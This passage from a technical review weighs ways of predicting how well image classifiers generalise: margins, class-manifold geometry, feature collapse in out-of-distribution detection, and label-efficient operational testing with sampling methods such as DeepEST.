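This entry averaged 22.9 out of 100 on the four deciding groups, ranging from 9.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) to 44.0 on photographs of flowers. It scored 0.00 on a practice group of CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary average of the margins scored 39.95 on house numbers but only 1.87 on CIFAR-10. The regression had done very well on CIFAR-10, but it had the advantage of learning from hundreds of networks much like the ones it was tested on.

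The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. Natekar and Sharma's clustering index scored 1.76 on the CIFAR-10 networks at the first layer and 25.22 at the third-to-last layer. They could recommend the later layer only when the networks' designs are known.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested margins again on all 550 networks. They ranked the networks in each group by average margin and compared that ranking with the ranking by test accuracy, using Kendall's correlation. This correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs are in the right order. The correlation averaged 0.51 over the eight groups for margins at the first hidden layer, and 0.42 for margins over all hidden layers. For Fashion-MNIST, the first-layer correlation was −0.07, slightly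 worse than guessing.

The best margin in their comparison was measured in image space. Mouton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. This margin averaged 0.66, or about 83% of pairs in the right order, compared with 0.24 for ordinary image-space margins. Ordinary margins did worse partly because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction that real images never take. For example, the edge pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so a boundary that an image can reach only by changing them is irrelevant to new digits. The constrained margin scored only 0.23 for one group of networks, but 0.67 for an otherwise identical group with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training.

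### What recent work says about these predictors

Two works from 2026 still support margins. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), relying on earlier research, counts margin-based measures among the strongest predictors of generalisation. *Neural Expansion* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It defines an input's generalisation interval as roughly how far the input can move in a given direction before its class changes. If the scores change at a constant rate, this interval is at least as long as the gap between the top two scores divided by the sum of the rates at which all the scores change. A larger gap therefore raises this minimum, as long as the rates don't grow with it. This explains why new inputs close to the training examples should get the right class, but it guarantees nothing for inputs further away.

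Zhang and Louis (2025) are more critical, arguing in *Position* that many measures computed on trained networks are fragile: small changes in training can alter them drastically while barely affecting the test error. Their main example is the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights. When they trained ResNet-50 on growing samples of Fashion-MNIST with one common training algorithm, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily. With another algorithm at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. Dividing the path norm by the margin didn't solve the problem.

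One could reply that the whole distribution of margins, properly scaled, is more reliable than a norm. Zhang and Louis answer that improved variants, including ones that take margins into account, also reverse their trends under mild changes in training, though the results they present in most detail concern the path norm. They would keep such measures, but they want anyone who proposes one to report how it responds to the learning rate and the training algorithm, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted all its training data. The scaled latent margins already meet another of their demands, since rescaling a layer leaves them unchanged.

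### Measuring the shape of class point clouds

Chou and colleagues instead try to forecast how useful a network's latent vectors will be for classes it was never trained on. They use the last hidden layer, where the latent vectors of each class form a cloud of points. They call this cloud an object manifold and treat it as a solid shape that includes every point between its members.

The method uses random projections to measure how well separated the clouds are. A projection flattens a space to fewer dimensions, as a shadow flattens a solid object. If two clouds in a 256-dimensional space are compact and far apart, a flat surface will usually still separate them after projection to a few dimensions. If they almost touch, most such projections will make them overlap. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable in at least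 half of all random projections. A low N_crit means the classes are easy to separate.

The theory also identifies which points matter most. For each random direction, it finds one point in each cloud, called an anchor point, that limits how well the clouds can be separated. Three measures then describe the anchor points:

- Effective dimension, D_eff, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the anchor points of a class vary.
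- Effective radius, R_eff, is the size of this variation relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin.
- Effective utility, Ψ_eff, lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the network has squeezed the clouds more than it needed to for separating them, and approaches 0 as they shrink to single points.

With P as the number of classes, the formula that connects them is

N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²)).

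With two classes, D_eff = 10, Ψ_eff = 0.9 and R_eff = 1, N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the radius raises the bracket from 2 to 5 and lowers N_crit to about 4.4. Halving the dimension instead lowers it to about 5.6.

The formula is exact because of how its measures are defined. The theory uses three averages computed from the anchor points, a, b and c, where a is N_crit. It defines D_eff = b/P, R_eff² = c/(b − c) and Ψ_eff = c/a. The bracket becomes b/c, so the right-hand side reduces to b divided by (c/a)(b/c), which is a. The formula therefore divides the separability of the familiar classes into parts, but it implies nothing about new classes. Chou and colleagues had to test experimentally which parts, if any, could forecast performance on those.

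### Networks with similar accuracy but different shapes

They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10. For each pairing of a design with one of two training algorithms, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starting points. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%, so accuracy barely distinguished them.

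They then used a linear probe to test each network on classes it hadn't been trained on. They froze the network, removed its last step and trained a new linear classifier on the latent vectors of labelled images from the new classes. These images came from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10, or from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which they shrank to the size of the CIFAR images.

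Networks with almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed widely in their performance on the new classes. Test accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with this performance. Effective dimension and utility correlated strongly and positively with it across designs, depths, training algorithms and both sets of new classes. Chou and colleagues got similar results when they computed the markers on the training images alone.

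A higher dimension can help with learning new classes, even though the formula shows that it makes the familiar ones harder to separate. Natekar and Sharma took tight clusters as a sign of good generalisation, and *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) relates the dimension of latent vectors to a network's generalisation error, most strongly in deeper layers, but both works concern new examples of the same classes. Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs gives every cat almost the same latent vector. It can be excellent at its task, yet no linear probe on those vectors could learn to separate ginger cats from black ones, because the information about colour is gone. A network with broader clouds may have kept that information.

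Chou and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that a network has specialised too much, perhaps by relying on shortcuts such as the grass behind cows in photographs. They haven't shown that this is the cause. They also point out that untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly. The rule that more dimensions are better therefore applies only among trained networks of similar accuracy.

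### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

The next test used networks trained by others. The PyTorch software library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues measured the effective dimension and utility of both sets. If one set was higher on both markers by more than the measurement uncertainty, they predicted that it would do better on new classes. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained linear probes on nine other image collections, including flowers, cars, aircraft, food and skin lesions.

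They report that the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%), whereas choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37.22%. They write that the markers yielded a prediction for 15 architectures, which would make 135 comparisons across the nine collections. Their results table lists only 14 architectures, which gives 126 comparisons, and its entries add up to 92. The 37.22% evidently has a different base, since it corresponds to 67 of all 180 comparisons, including those for the six architectures without a prediction. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times (32%), so the reported percentages slightly understate the markers' lead.

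The markers favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 pairs. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), seven fewer than the markers (73%). That difference comes entirely from WideResNet-50, the only architecture for which the markers favoured the newer weights. Nobody would have had a good reason to adopt this rule in advance, but the 73% is still weak evidence that the markers distinguish good weights from bad ones in general. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each of the 14 verdicts is counted nine times.

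The results also varied by type of network. For the three vision transformers, which use a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the markers were right in 12 of 27 comparisons, slightly worse than chance. For the other 11 architectures, they were right in 80 of 99. These totals also count small and large differences equally. For one of the RegNet networks, the older weights scored 41.77% on aircraft and the newer ones 28.01%, while for another, the two sets scored 71.10% and 71.19% on textures.

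### How rival markers compared

Several simpler markers also measure how far a network has compressed its classes. One comes from neural collapse, the tendency of the latent vectors of each class to shrink towards a single point late in training. Its usual score is

NC1 = (1/P) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W is the covariance of latent vectors within classes, Σ_B is the covariance between classes, † marks a kind of inverse and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The score is in effect the spread within classes divided by the spread between them, so a lower value means more collapse. Numerical rank counts the directions in which a class varies noticeably, with a cut-off at a thousandth of its largest variation. The participation ratio also estimates the number of directions, but gives more weight to the larger ones. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a class along its main directions, the ratio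 is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Three equal variances give exactly 3, while variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give about 1.2.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio was among the strong predictors. Neural collapse gave weaker or less consistent results. Numerical rank did well in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with one of the algorithms. Chou and colleagues suspect that neural collapse and numerical rank are not tied closely enough to classification, although the participation ratio has the same limitation and still predicted well.

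On the ImageNet weights, the differences mostly disappeared. Chou and colleagues tried neural collapse, numerical rank, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone and in pairs. All the markers and combinations were right 62% to 76% of the time, and some slightly outperformed effective dimension and utility. A marker isn't used to predict the better of two sets of weights when it can't separate them clearly, so these percentages may cover different comparisons. Even so, there is little reason to prefer the more elaborate theory for choosing between weights. Chou and colleagues accept this, and say they aimed to show that geometric markers as a group are better than ImageNet accuracy.

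### Corrupted images and the deployed classifier

Chou and colleagues got a different result when the classes stayed the same. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same kinds of images with added noise, fog, changed brightness or contrast, coarse pixels and other damage. Each network could use its own classifier, so they didn't need a probe. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the damaged images, though it didn't always work. The link between compressed clouds and poor performance did not hold for these images, so a measure that helps to forecast one kind of generalisation may not help to forecast another.

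This limit matters at least as much as the main finding to anyone who wants to know how a classifier will do in use, because a linear probe doesn't measure a deployed classifier's errors. The 41.60% that MobileNet's older weights score on aircraft is the accuracy of a new classifier that researchers trained on labelled photographs of aircraft. The original network has no outputs for those aircraft types. The probe shows whether the latent vectors contain information that someone could use after collecting labels and retraining the last step, not how often the original classifier would misname a familiar object in a new setting. The cat network that lost all information about colour would do badly on the probe, but it could still tell cats from dogs, and the loss might even help when the lighting changes.

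The advantage can also disappear if developers retrain the whole network rather than just the last step. When Chou and colleagues did this for flowers and cars, the older and newer weights reached similar accuracies, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

The field photographs of diseased leaves fall between these two tests, since their classes were familiar but a natural background is a bigger change than added noise. The success on new classes and the failure on damaged images therefore don't settle whether geometric markers would have predicted the drop in accuracy on these photographs. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) relates the geometry of familiar data to accuracy under a shift, and breaks the relationship down by class. The geometric measures were strongly predictive for some classes but less so for others, including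 those that stayed easy under the shift. A single marker for the whole network could therefore indicate good generalisation even when the network fails on one disease.

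## The view that only labelled operational data can support such a claim

Both views so far assume that an unfamiliar input will have an unfamiliar latent vector. Sceptics object that the network's training also shapes its latent space. A network is trained only to tell its classes apart, so it can discard any feature that doesn't help. Two inputs that differ only in a discarded feature get the same latent vector, so no latent distance can reveal the difference. Sceptics accept that distances can help testers choose which operational inputs to label, but not that distances can replace the labels.

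### Feature collapse

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this loss of distinctions feature collapse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced a simple case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small ResNet on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it photographs of dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and their latent vectors overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance from the training data distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. A dog whose latent vector fell in the middle of the cats' vectors would also have a low DSA, so a tester would rank it among the least surprising inputs, even though every answer the network could give would be wrong.

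Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. To test how well any distance could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on latent vectors from both familiar and new classes, which a real detector could never do in advance. Even this classifier made errors on the harder collections. With the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, its AUC was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might do better.

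They also found that many directions in latent space are irrelevant to a given novelty and just add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most with one set of new images made detection worse on others, so a tester would need to know what kind of novelty to expect.

Collapse can hide even gross differences if all the training images are of one kind. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, trained a network on images of colon tissue. They set a distance threshold that 95% of ordinary tissue images would pass, then counted how many foreign images passed too. Using nearest-neighbour distances in the network's own latent space, 26.7% of handwritten digits passed as familiar. In the latent space of DINOv2, a network that others had trained on a wide variety of images,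 none did. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 53% for digits, but the results show that this is an average over eight foreign collections for a detector that uses softmax confidence. For digits alone, that detector missed 38.2%.)

Yang and colleagues prove that a network which keeps only the information it needs to predict its labels must lose whatever all its training images have in common. If every training image is a tissue slide, for example, the fact that an image is a slide doesn't help the network identify the tissue. Real networks discard less than this ideal one, and the researchers did not measure the lost information directly.

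A general-purpose latent space isn't a complete solution either. DINOv2 missed 67.4% of images of tissue types left out of training, while the tissue network missed 40.0%. Yang and colleagues therefore used DINOv2 to reject foreign images and the tissue network to judge the rest. On average, this combination let through 0.2% of foreign images and missed 41.5% of images of new tissue types. It did poorly on photographs of rocks, because outliers in the training data, such as a marble countertop, pushed the threshold so high that 52.5% of foreign images passed.

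Learning the latent space without labels can fail too. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail when the features such training relies on are independent of those that determine the label. In one case, a network's representation gave little weight to the eyebrows and mouth, which matter most for recognising facial expressions.

Poor detection scores can have causes other than collapse. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces part of the poor performance on one benchmark to a class that the benchmark treated as new, although the network had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911.

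Collapse is also not always harmful. A good leaf classifier should ignore whether a leaf lies on soil or on grey card, but a network that ignores the difference between dogs and cats will get every dog wrong. The inputs lie close to the training data in both cases, so a tester needs the correct label to tell whether the collapse is harmful.

### Training a network to preserve distances

Some researchers try to prevent collapse during training. They require the distance between two latent vectors to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

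L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′),

where h(x) is the latent vector of x and d is a chosen distance between inputs. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in an input from having huge effects.

One method, the gradient penalty, adds a term to the training objective that penalises latent vectors for changing too quickly or too slowly with the input. Spectral normalisation requires less computation. It divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. This works with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. If g can change by at most half as much as its input does, two inputs 10 units apart will be between 5 and 15 units apart after the layer. After ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum distance is only about 0.01 units.

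*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer, which makes the network's uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. This method, SNGP, detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary network and did at least as well as most other single-network methods. DUE, the method in *On Feature Collapse*, also uses a Gaussian process and reportedly takes no longer to train than an ordinary network.

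The gradient penalty requires extra calculation at every training step, and spectral normalisation restricts developers to networks with residual layers. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) describes both drawbacks and proposes DDAR, an add-on layer that works with other network designs and relaxes the limits on distance.

Choosing the input distance d is a harder problem. Spectral normalisation uses ordinary Euclidean distance, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) considers a doubtful choice for complex data such as images. Moving a leaf a few pixels to the left can change thousands of pixel values without changing the diagnosis, while a small fungal spot changes few pixels and may determine the diagnosis. Any continuous function that maps all possible lists of 150,528 numbers into 256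 dimensions must also give some different lists the same representation.

Testers can check whether collapse has occurred for a particular kind of new input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares how densely training data surround the latent vectors of new and familiar inputs. If the two ranges of density don't overlap, none of those new inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. The check covers only the kinds of new input that the tester includes. Even if a network preserved every relevant distance, those distances would measure how unusual an input was, but not whether the network classified it correctly.

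### Equal accuracy, different behaviour in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, raise a separate problem. The same training procedure can produce many networks that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently in use. They call such a procedure underspecified because the data and training objective don't determine which of these networks the developer gets.

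For example, one leaf network might recognise a disease by its spots and another by a background that happens to appear with the disease throughout the collection. Like Verma's fake-news classifier, the second network would do well on held-out examples and badly elsewhere.

Supporters of latent geometry can reply that it might distinguish such networks. Chou and colleagues did find large geometric differences between networks of similar accuracy, but these differences failed to predict accuracy on damaged images of the same classes. Sceptics can also point out that no calculation from latent vectors alone can give the error rate in every situation. Under concept shift, the correct answers change, so the error rate can change even though the inputs, the network and all the latent distances stay the same.

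### Operational profiles and random samples

Software engineers have long estimated reliability by testing programs on the inputs that users are likely to enter. An operational profile describes expected use in terms of probabilities. For a leaf-disease app, it might predict that 60% of photographs will show tomatoes, 30% apples and 10% grapes, and that a third of each will be blurred. Operational testing samples tests from this profile, so the failure rate in the tests estimates the failure rate in use.

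For a neural network, testers can use a large collection of real inputs instead of writing out a profile. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, call this the operational dataset. Its inputs have no labels, and the tester can afford to label only a few. With a simple random sample of n inputs, the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. If the true rate is p, the estimate's variance is

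p(1 − p) / n.

The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the estimate's error. If the sample is drawn without repeats from a dataset of N inputs, the variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), which makes it slightly lower.

Random sampling needs no assumptions about the latent space, but it finds few errors when the network is accurate. If a network is right 99% of the time, labelling 200 random inputs will reveal only about two errors. Guerriero and colleagues want a sample that contains more errors, which developers can learn from, but still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

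*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) had already proposed using the network's latent vectors to choose which inputs to label. It treats coverage as a way to reduce the variance of an estimate rather than as a measure of test quality.

### How distances can reduce the number of labels

Suppose a tester has 1,000 operational inputs, 900 near the class centres and 100 far from them. The network misclassifies 1% of the near inputs and 30% of the far ones, but the tester doesn't know this. That makes 9 + 30 = 39 errors, so the true error rate is 3.9%.

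The tester labels 50 inputs from each group. On average, these will include 0.5 errors from the near group and 15 from the far group, or 15.5% of the sample. This raw rate is about four times too high, because far inputs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the dataset. The tester can correct for this by weighting each group by its true share:

estimated error rate = 0.9 × (near errors / 50) + 0.1 × (far errors / 50).

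If the sample contains 15 far errors, the estimate is 3.0% with no near errors and 4.8% with one. Over many samples, the estimates average 3.9%.

Variances add in the same way, except that the weights are squared:

0.9² × (0.01 × 0.99)/50 + 0.1² × (0.30 × 0.70)/50 ≈ 0.000202.

The standard error is therefore about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 100 random labels. (Both figures are for sampling with replacement; without replacement, they would be about 1.3 and 1.8.) A random sample would need about 185 labels to be as precise as the weighted one.

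If distance carried no information, both groups would have an error rate of 3.9%. The weighted estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise to about 2.5 points, because the tester would have used half the labels on a tenth of the inputs. The 100 labels would then give only as much precision as about 61 labels on randomly chosen inputs.

A more cautious tester could label 90 near inputs and 10 far ones, in proportion to the sizes of the groups:

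| How the tester spends 100 labels | Expected errors found if distance is informative | Standard error if distance is informative | Standard error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.9 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 near, 50 far, weighted | 15.5 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 90 near, 10 far, weighted | 3.9 | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |

The proportional sample improves the estimate less, but it doesn't make the estimate worse if distance turns out to be useless. It also finds no more errors than a random sample.

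Feature collapse does much less damage here than when a tester treats distance as evidence of quality. If some dangerous inputs collapse into the near group, they raise the error rate there, and the tester estimates that rate from labels. A misleading distance makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every input has a chance of selection and the weights reflect that chance.

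### DeepEST

Guerriero and colleagues built a more aggressive method called DeepEST, which looks for errors as it goes. It uses an auxiliary variable, a score that the tester can compute without labels and expects to be related to errors. They tried low confidence, DSA, and Kim and colleagues' density-based surprise score. They also tried a combination that treats an answer as likely to be correct if confidence is high and DSA is low. DeepEST works as follows:

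1. Choose the first input at random and label it.
2. For each further input, use the scores with probability 0.8 and choose at random otherwise.
3. When using the scores, favour unlabelled inputs with high scores, provided the sample already contains an input whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. After each label, estimate the total number of errors in the dataset, counting a new error as 1/q errors if the chance of selecting that input was q.
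5. Average these estimates over all steps and divide by the size of the dataset.

The correction in the fourth step removes the bias but can make the estimate erratic. In a dataset of 10,000, an input with a score near zero has about a 0.2/10,000 chance of being selected, because the method can pick it only when choosing at random. If the network gets that input wrong, the error counts as 50,000 errors. With 200 labels, this adds about 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.5 for an error in a simple random sample of the same size.

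The researchers tested DeepEST on five pairings of a network with an image collection. For each pairing, they treated the 10,000 standard test images as the operational dataset, chose 200 to label, and repeated the selection 30 times. In the table, relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of DeepEST, so values above 1 favour DeepEST.

| Network and images | True accuracy | Errors found at random | Errors found with DSA | Errors found with the combination | Relative precision with DSA | Relative precision with the combination |
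|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 30.2 | 11.9 | 1.32 | 7.86 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 37.6 | 24.1 | 0.85 | 16.81 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 98.3 | 70.8 | 0.21 | 2.81 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 16.8 | 24.9 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 78.2 | 108.7 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

DeepEST always found more errors than random sampling, but with DSA alone its estimate was less precise for four of the five networks. For three of them, the mean squared error was four to five times as large as with random sampling, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the other two networks the mean squared errors were close to those of random sampling, and with only 30 repetitions such small differences could easily be due to chance. Using confidence alone found the most errors for every network but gave less precise estimates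 than random sampling for all five. Combining the two gave more precise estimates than random sampling for three networks and less precise ones for two. At least with this method, these results support using distance to find errors much more than using it to measure an error rate.

### Later comparisons of sampling methods

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared DeepEST with seven other sampling methods. They trained new networks and set aside 15,000 to 60,500 images per collection as operational data, partly because Recht and colleagues had found that networks were 3% to 15% less accurate on newly collected images resembling CIFAR-10 than their published accuracies.

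Most methods, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well. DeepEST did worse, and so did a two-stage method that first chose a group of inputs with high scores and then an input from that group. The two-stage method's estimates jumped whenever it found an error that the network had made with high confidence.

A simpler method offered a better compromise between finding errors and estimating accuracy. It draws each input with a probability proportional to its score, then divides each result by that probability when estimating accuracy. With low confidence as the score and 200 labels, it found an average of 69.8 errors on MNIST, compared with 14.6 for random sampling, and estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did. With DSA as the score, it found only 24.7. On CIFAR-100, the confidence-based version found more errors but estimated accuracy less precisely.

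In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models that classify code. The models classified code by whether two pieces do the same thing, whether it contains a security vulnerability, or whether its authors have admitted to problems that will make it hard to maintain (technical debt). The table gives results for 200 labels. Stratified sampling splits the inputs into groups by score, as in the example with near and far inputs. The typical error is the median over models of the root mean squared error.

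| Task | Typical error, random | Typical error, stratified on DSA | Typical error, DeepEST with DSA | Failures found: random / stratified / DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code | 2.5 points | 1.9 points | 5.6 points | 40.6 / 39.6 / 88.4 |
| Technical debt | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 8.3 points | 79.8 / 67.0 / 119.3 |
| Vulnerabilities | 3.4 points | 2.9 points | 8.9 points | 77.0 / 76.9 / 74.9 |

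Stratifying on DSA improved the estimate on all three tasks. Random sampling would have needed roughly 1.4 to 2.4 times as many labels to be equally precise. But Asgari and colleagues tried 84 combinations of score and sampling method, so some would have beaten random sampling by luck. DSA's advantage was also less consistent when they varied the number of labels from 50 to 800.

The evidence is stronger for KCenterHT, a method that spreads its groups across the full range of a score. It gave more precise estimates than random sampling with all seven scores on all three tasks. Four of these scores use only the model's output probabilities, so the improvement doesn't depend on latent distances. Over all sample sizes, two latent scores other than DSA gave the most precise estimates, while confidence and a small gap between the top two probabilities were best for finding failures.

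Computing the scores took a median of about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs, including running the model. That is little time compared with labelling if a security analyst must judge each example. Testers can also apply these methods to general-purpose language models, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* shows on three collections of texts that express positive or negative opinions.

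None of these comparisons used inputs from a system in operation. Asgari and colleagues treated ordinary test sets as operational data, and the two image studies also used standard datasets. The results therefore show how efficiently a sample can estimate accuracy on a given pool of inputs, but not how well that pool represents future use.

### When labels are unavailable or failures are rare

People who rely on latent measures can reply that developers often have to decide whether to release a network before any operational data exist. The developers of a new leaf app could run a pilot and label the photographs farmers send, but they would still need some evidence that the pilot was safe to start. In a medical or driving system, the first operational errors might injure someone. Latent distances can at least help developers choose further tests at this stage.

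Labelled data also go out of date. An estimate from June's photographs may not hold in September, when there may be new diseases or a different phone camera. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo warn in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) that conditions nobody considered before release can make a network perform very differently in operation than testers estimated. The sceptics' method therefore requires new labels for as long as the network is in use.

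Rare failures are a more serious problem. In their 2021 experiments, Guerriero and colleagues found that 18 of 30 small random samples from the most accurate network contained no errors, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. For a network with an error rate of 0.95%, a sample of 50 should contain no errors about 62% of the time.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly sampled, labelled inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once this chance falls to 5%, which takes roughly 3/p labels. This is about 3,000 labels for an error rate of one in a thousand and about 3 million for one in a million. Even one error in the sample raises the number needed.

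Weighted sampling reduces these numbers only if the rare failures have high scores. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose the tester finds no errors among the 50 labelled near inputs. The error rate in the near group could still be as high as 5.8% at the same level of confidence. Since this group makes up nine tenths of the dataset, it could add up to 5.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, however many far inputs the tester labels.

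## Is a large latent distance a sign of a nearby decision boundary?

Vekariya and colleagues distinguish inputs near a boundary from inputs in sparse regions, but when they explain distance-based surprise, they describe a latent vector far from the training data as near the decision boundary. Using LSCD to characterise regions near the boundaries relies on the same inference. Testers want borderline inputs because a small change to one can alter the network's answer. If distant inputs aren't borderline, testers who collect inputs with high scores aren't collecting the ones they want.

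The two-dimensional example shows that an input with a larger latent distance can be farther from the decision boundary. The training points of class A are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and those of class B are at (8, 0) and (10, 0), so the centroids are (1, 0) and (9, 0). Suppose the network's decision boundary is the vertical line x = 5, halfway between the centroids. P = (4, 0) is then 1 unit from the boundary, and Q = (2, 6) is 3 units from it. Q is about twice as far as P from the centroid of A (6.08 against 3), and its DSA is three times as high (1.0 against 0.33). Q scores higher on both measures because it lies far from the training data in a direction parallel to the boundary.

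A third input, R = (6, 0), also belongs to A but lies 1 unit beyond the boundary, so the network classifies it as B. R is 5 units from the centroid of A, closer than Q, which the network classifies correctly. Vekariya and colleagues write that in a well-trained network a correctly classified input is strictly closer to the centre of its class than a misclassified one. Q and R contradict this as a general rule. A well-trained network may rarely map typical test images of class A to where Q is, but LSCD is supposed to reward a test set for reaching sparse regions, and Q is in one.

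### What distance from the centre does guarantee

A short distance from the centroid does carry information about the boundary. Moving a latent vector by one unit can reduce its margin by at most one unit, so for a latent vector z and the centroid c of its class,

margin of z ≥ margin of c − ‖z − c‖.

The centroid of A is 4 units from the boundary, so any input within 1 unit of the centroid must be at least 3 units from the boundary, and the network must classify it as A. Q and R are more than 4 units from the centroid, so the right-hand side of the formula is negative and gives no information about how close they are to the boundary. If a class's centroid is far from every boundary, inputs near the centroid can't be borderline, but inputs far from it may be.

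High-dimensional layers leave a lot of room for inputs like Q. The predicted class depends only on the differences between the logits, and with ten classes, nine directions in the last hidden layer are enough to determine all of these differences. LeNet-5 has 84 numbers in that layer, so a latent vector could move in at least 75 independent directions without affecting any choice between classes. TinyCNN has 256 numbers and 38 classes, which leaves at least 219 such directions. Euclidean distance counts movement in these directions as much as movement towards a boundary.

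Inputs deep inside the wrong class can also have a high LSCD. Suppose a transformed image of class A lands at (9, 0), on the centroid of B. It is 8 units from the centroid of A, further than P, Q or R, but 4 units from the boundary. The misclassified images that Vekariya and colleagues generated from traffic signs had an LSCD of about 188, compared with 55.71 for the ordinary test set. This difference is equally consistent with images just across a boundary and images far beyond it.

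### Stretching the latent space without changing the network

The rankings also depend on the scale of each activation, which the network's predictions don't determine. In many networks, each unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so multiplying the unit's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's prediction for any input.

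Doing this to the first unit in the example stretches the first axis tenfold. The boundary moves to x = 50, P to (40, 0), Q to (20, 6) and R to (60, 0).

| Input | Predicted class | Distance to boundary, before / after | Distance to centroid of A, before / after | DSA, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 1 / 10 | 3 / 30 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Q | A | 3 / 30 | 6.08 / 11.7 | 1.0 / 0.1 |
| R | B | 1 / 10 | 5 / 50 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

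P now ranks above Q on both scores, although the two networks give the same output for every input. Because DSA divides one distance by another, it is sure to stay the same only when every axis stretches by the same factor, but each of the 84 units in LeNet-5's last hidden layer can have a different factor.

Training favours some scales over others. Weight decay, for example, discourages very uneven scaling between incoming and outgoing weights. But the resulting scale depends on training settings as well as on what the network does with its inputs.

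Vekariya and colleagues use the logit layer, where no later weights can compensate for stretching a single score. Distances there can still change in two ways without changing any predicted class. Multiplying all the final weights and constants by ten makes LSCD ten times larger, though it also raises the confidences. Adding the same number to every logit of an input doesn't even change the confidences. For example, logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 103 and 101, but the two latent vectors are about 141 units apart. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the final weights of every class shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount, but that amount differs between inputs, so LSCD and DSA can both change while all the probabilities stay the same.

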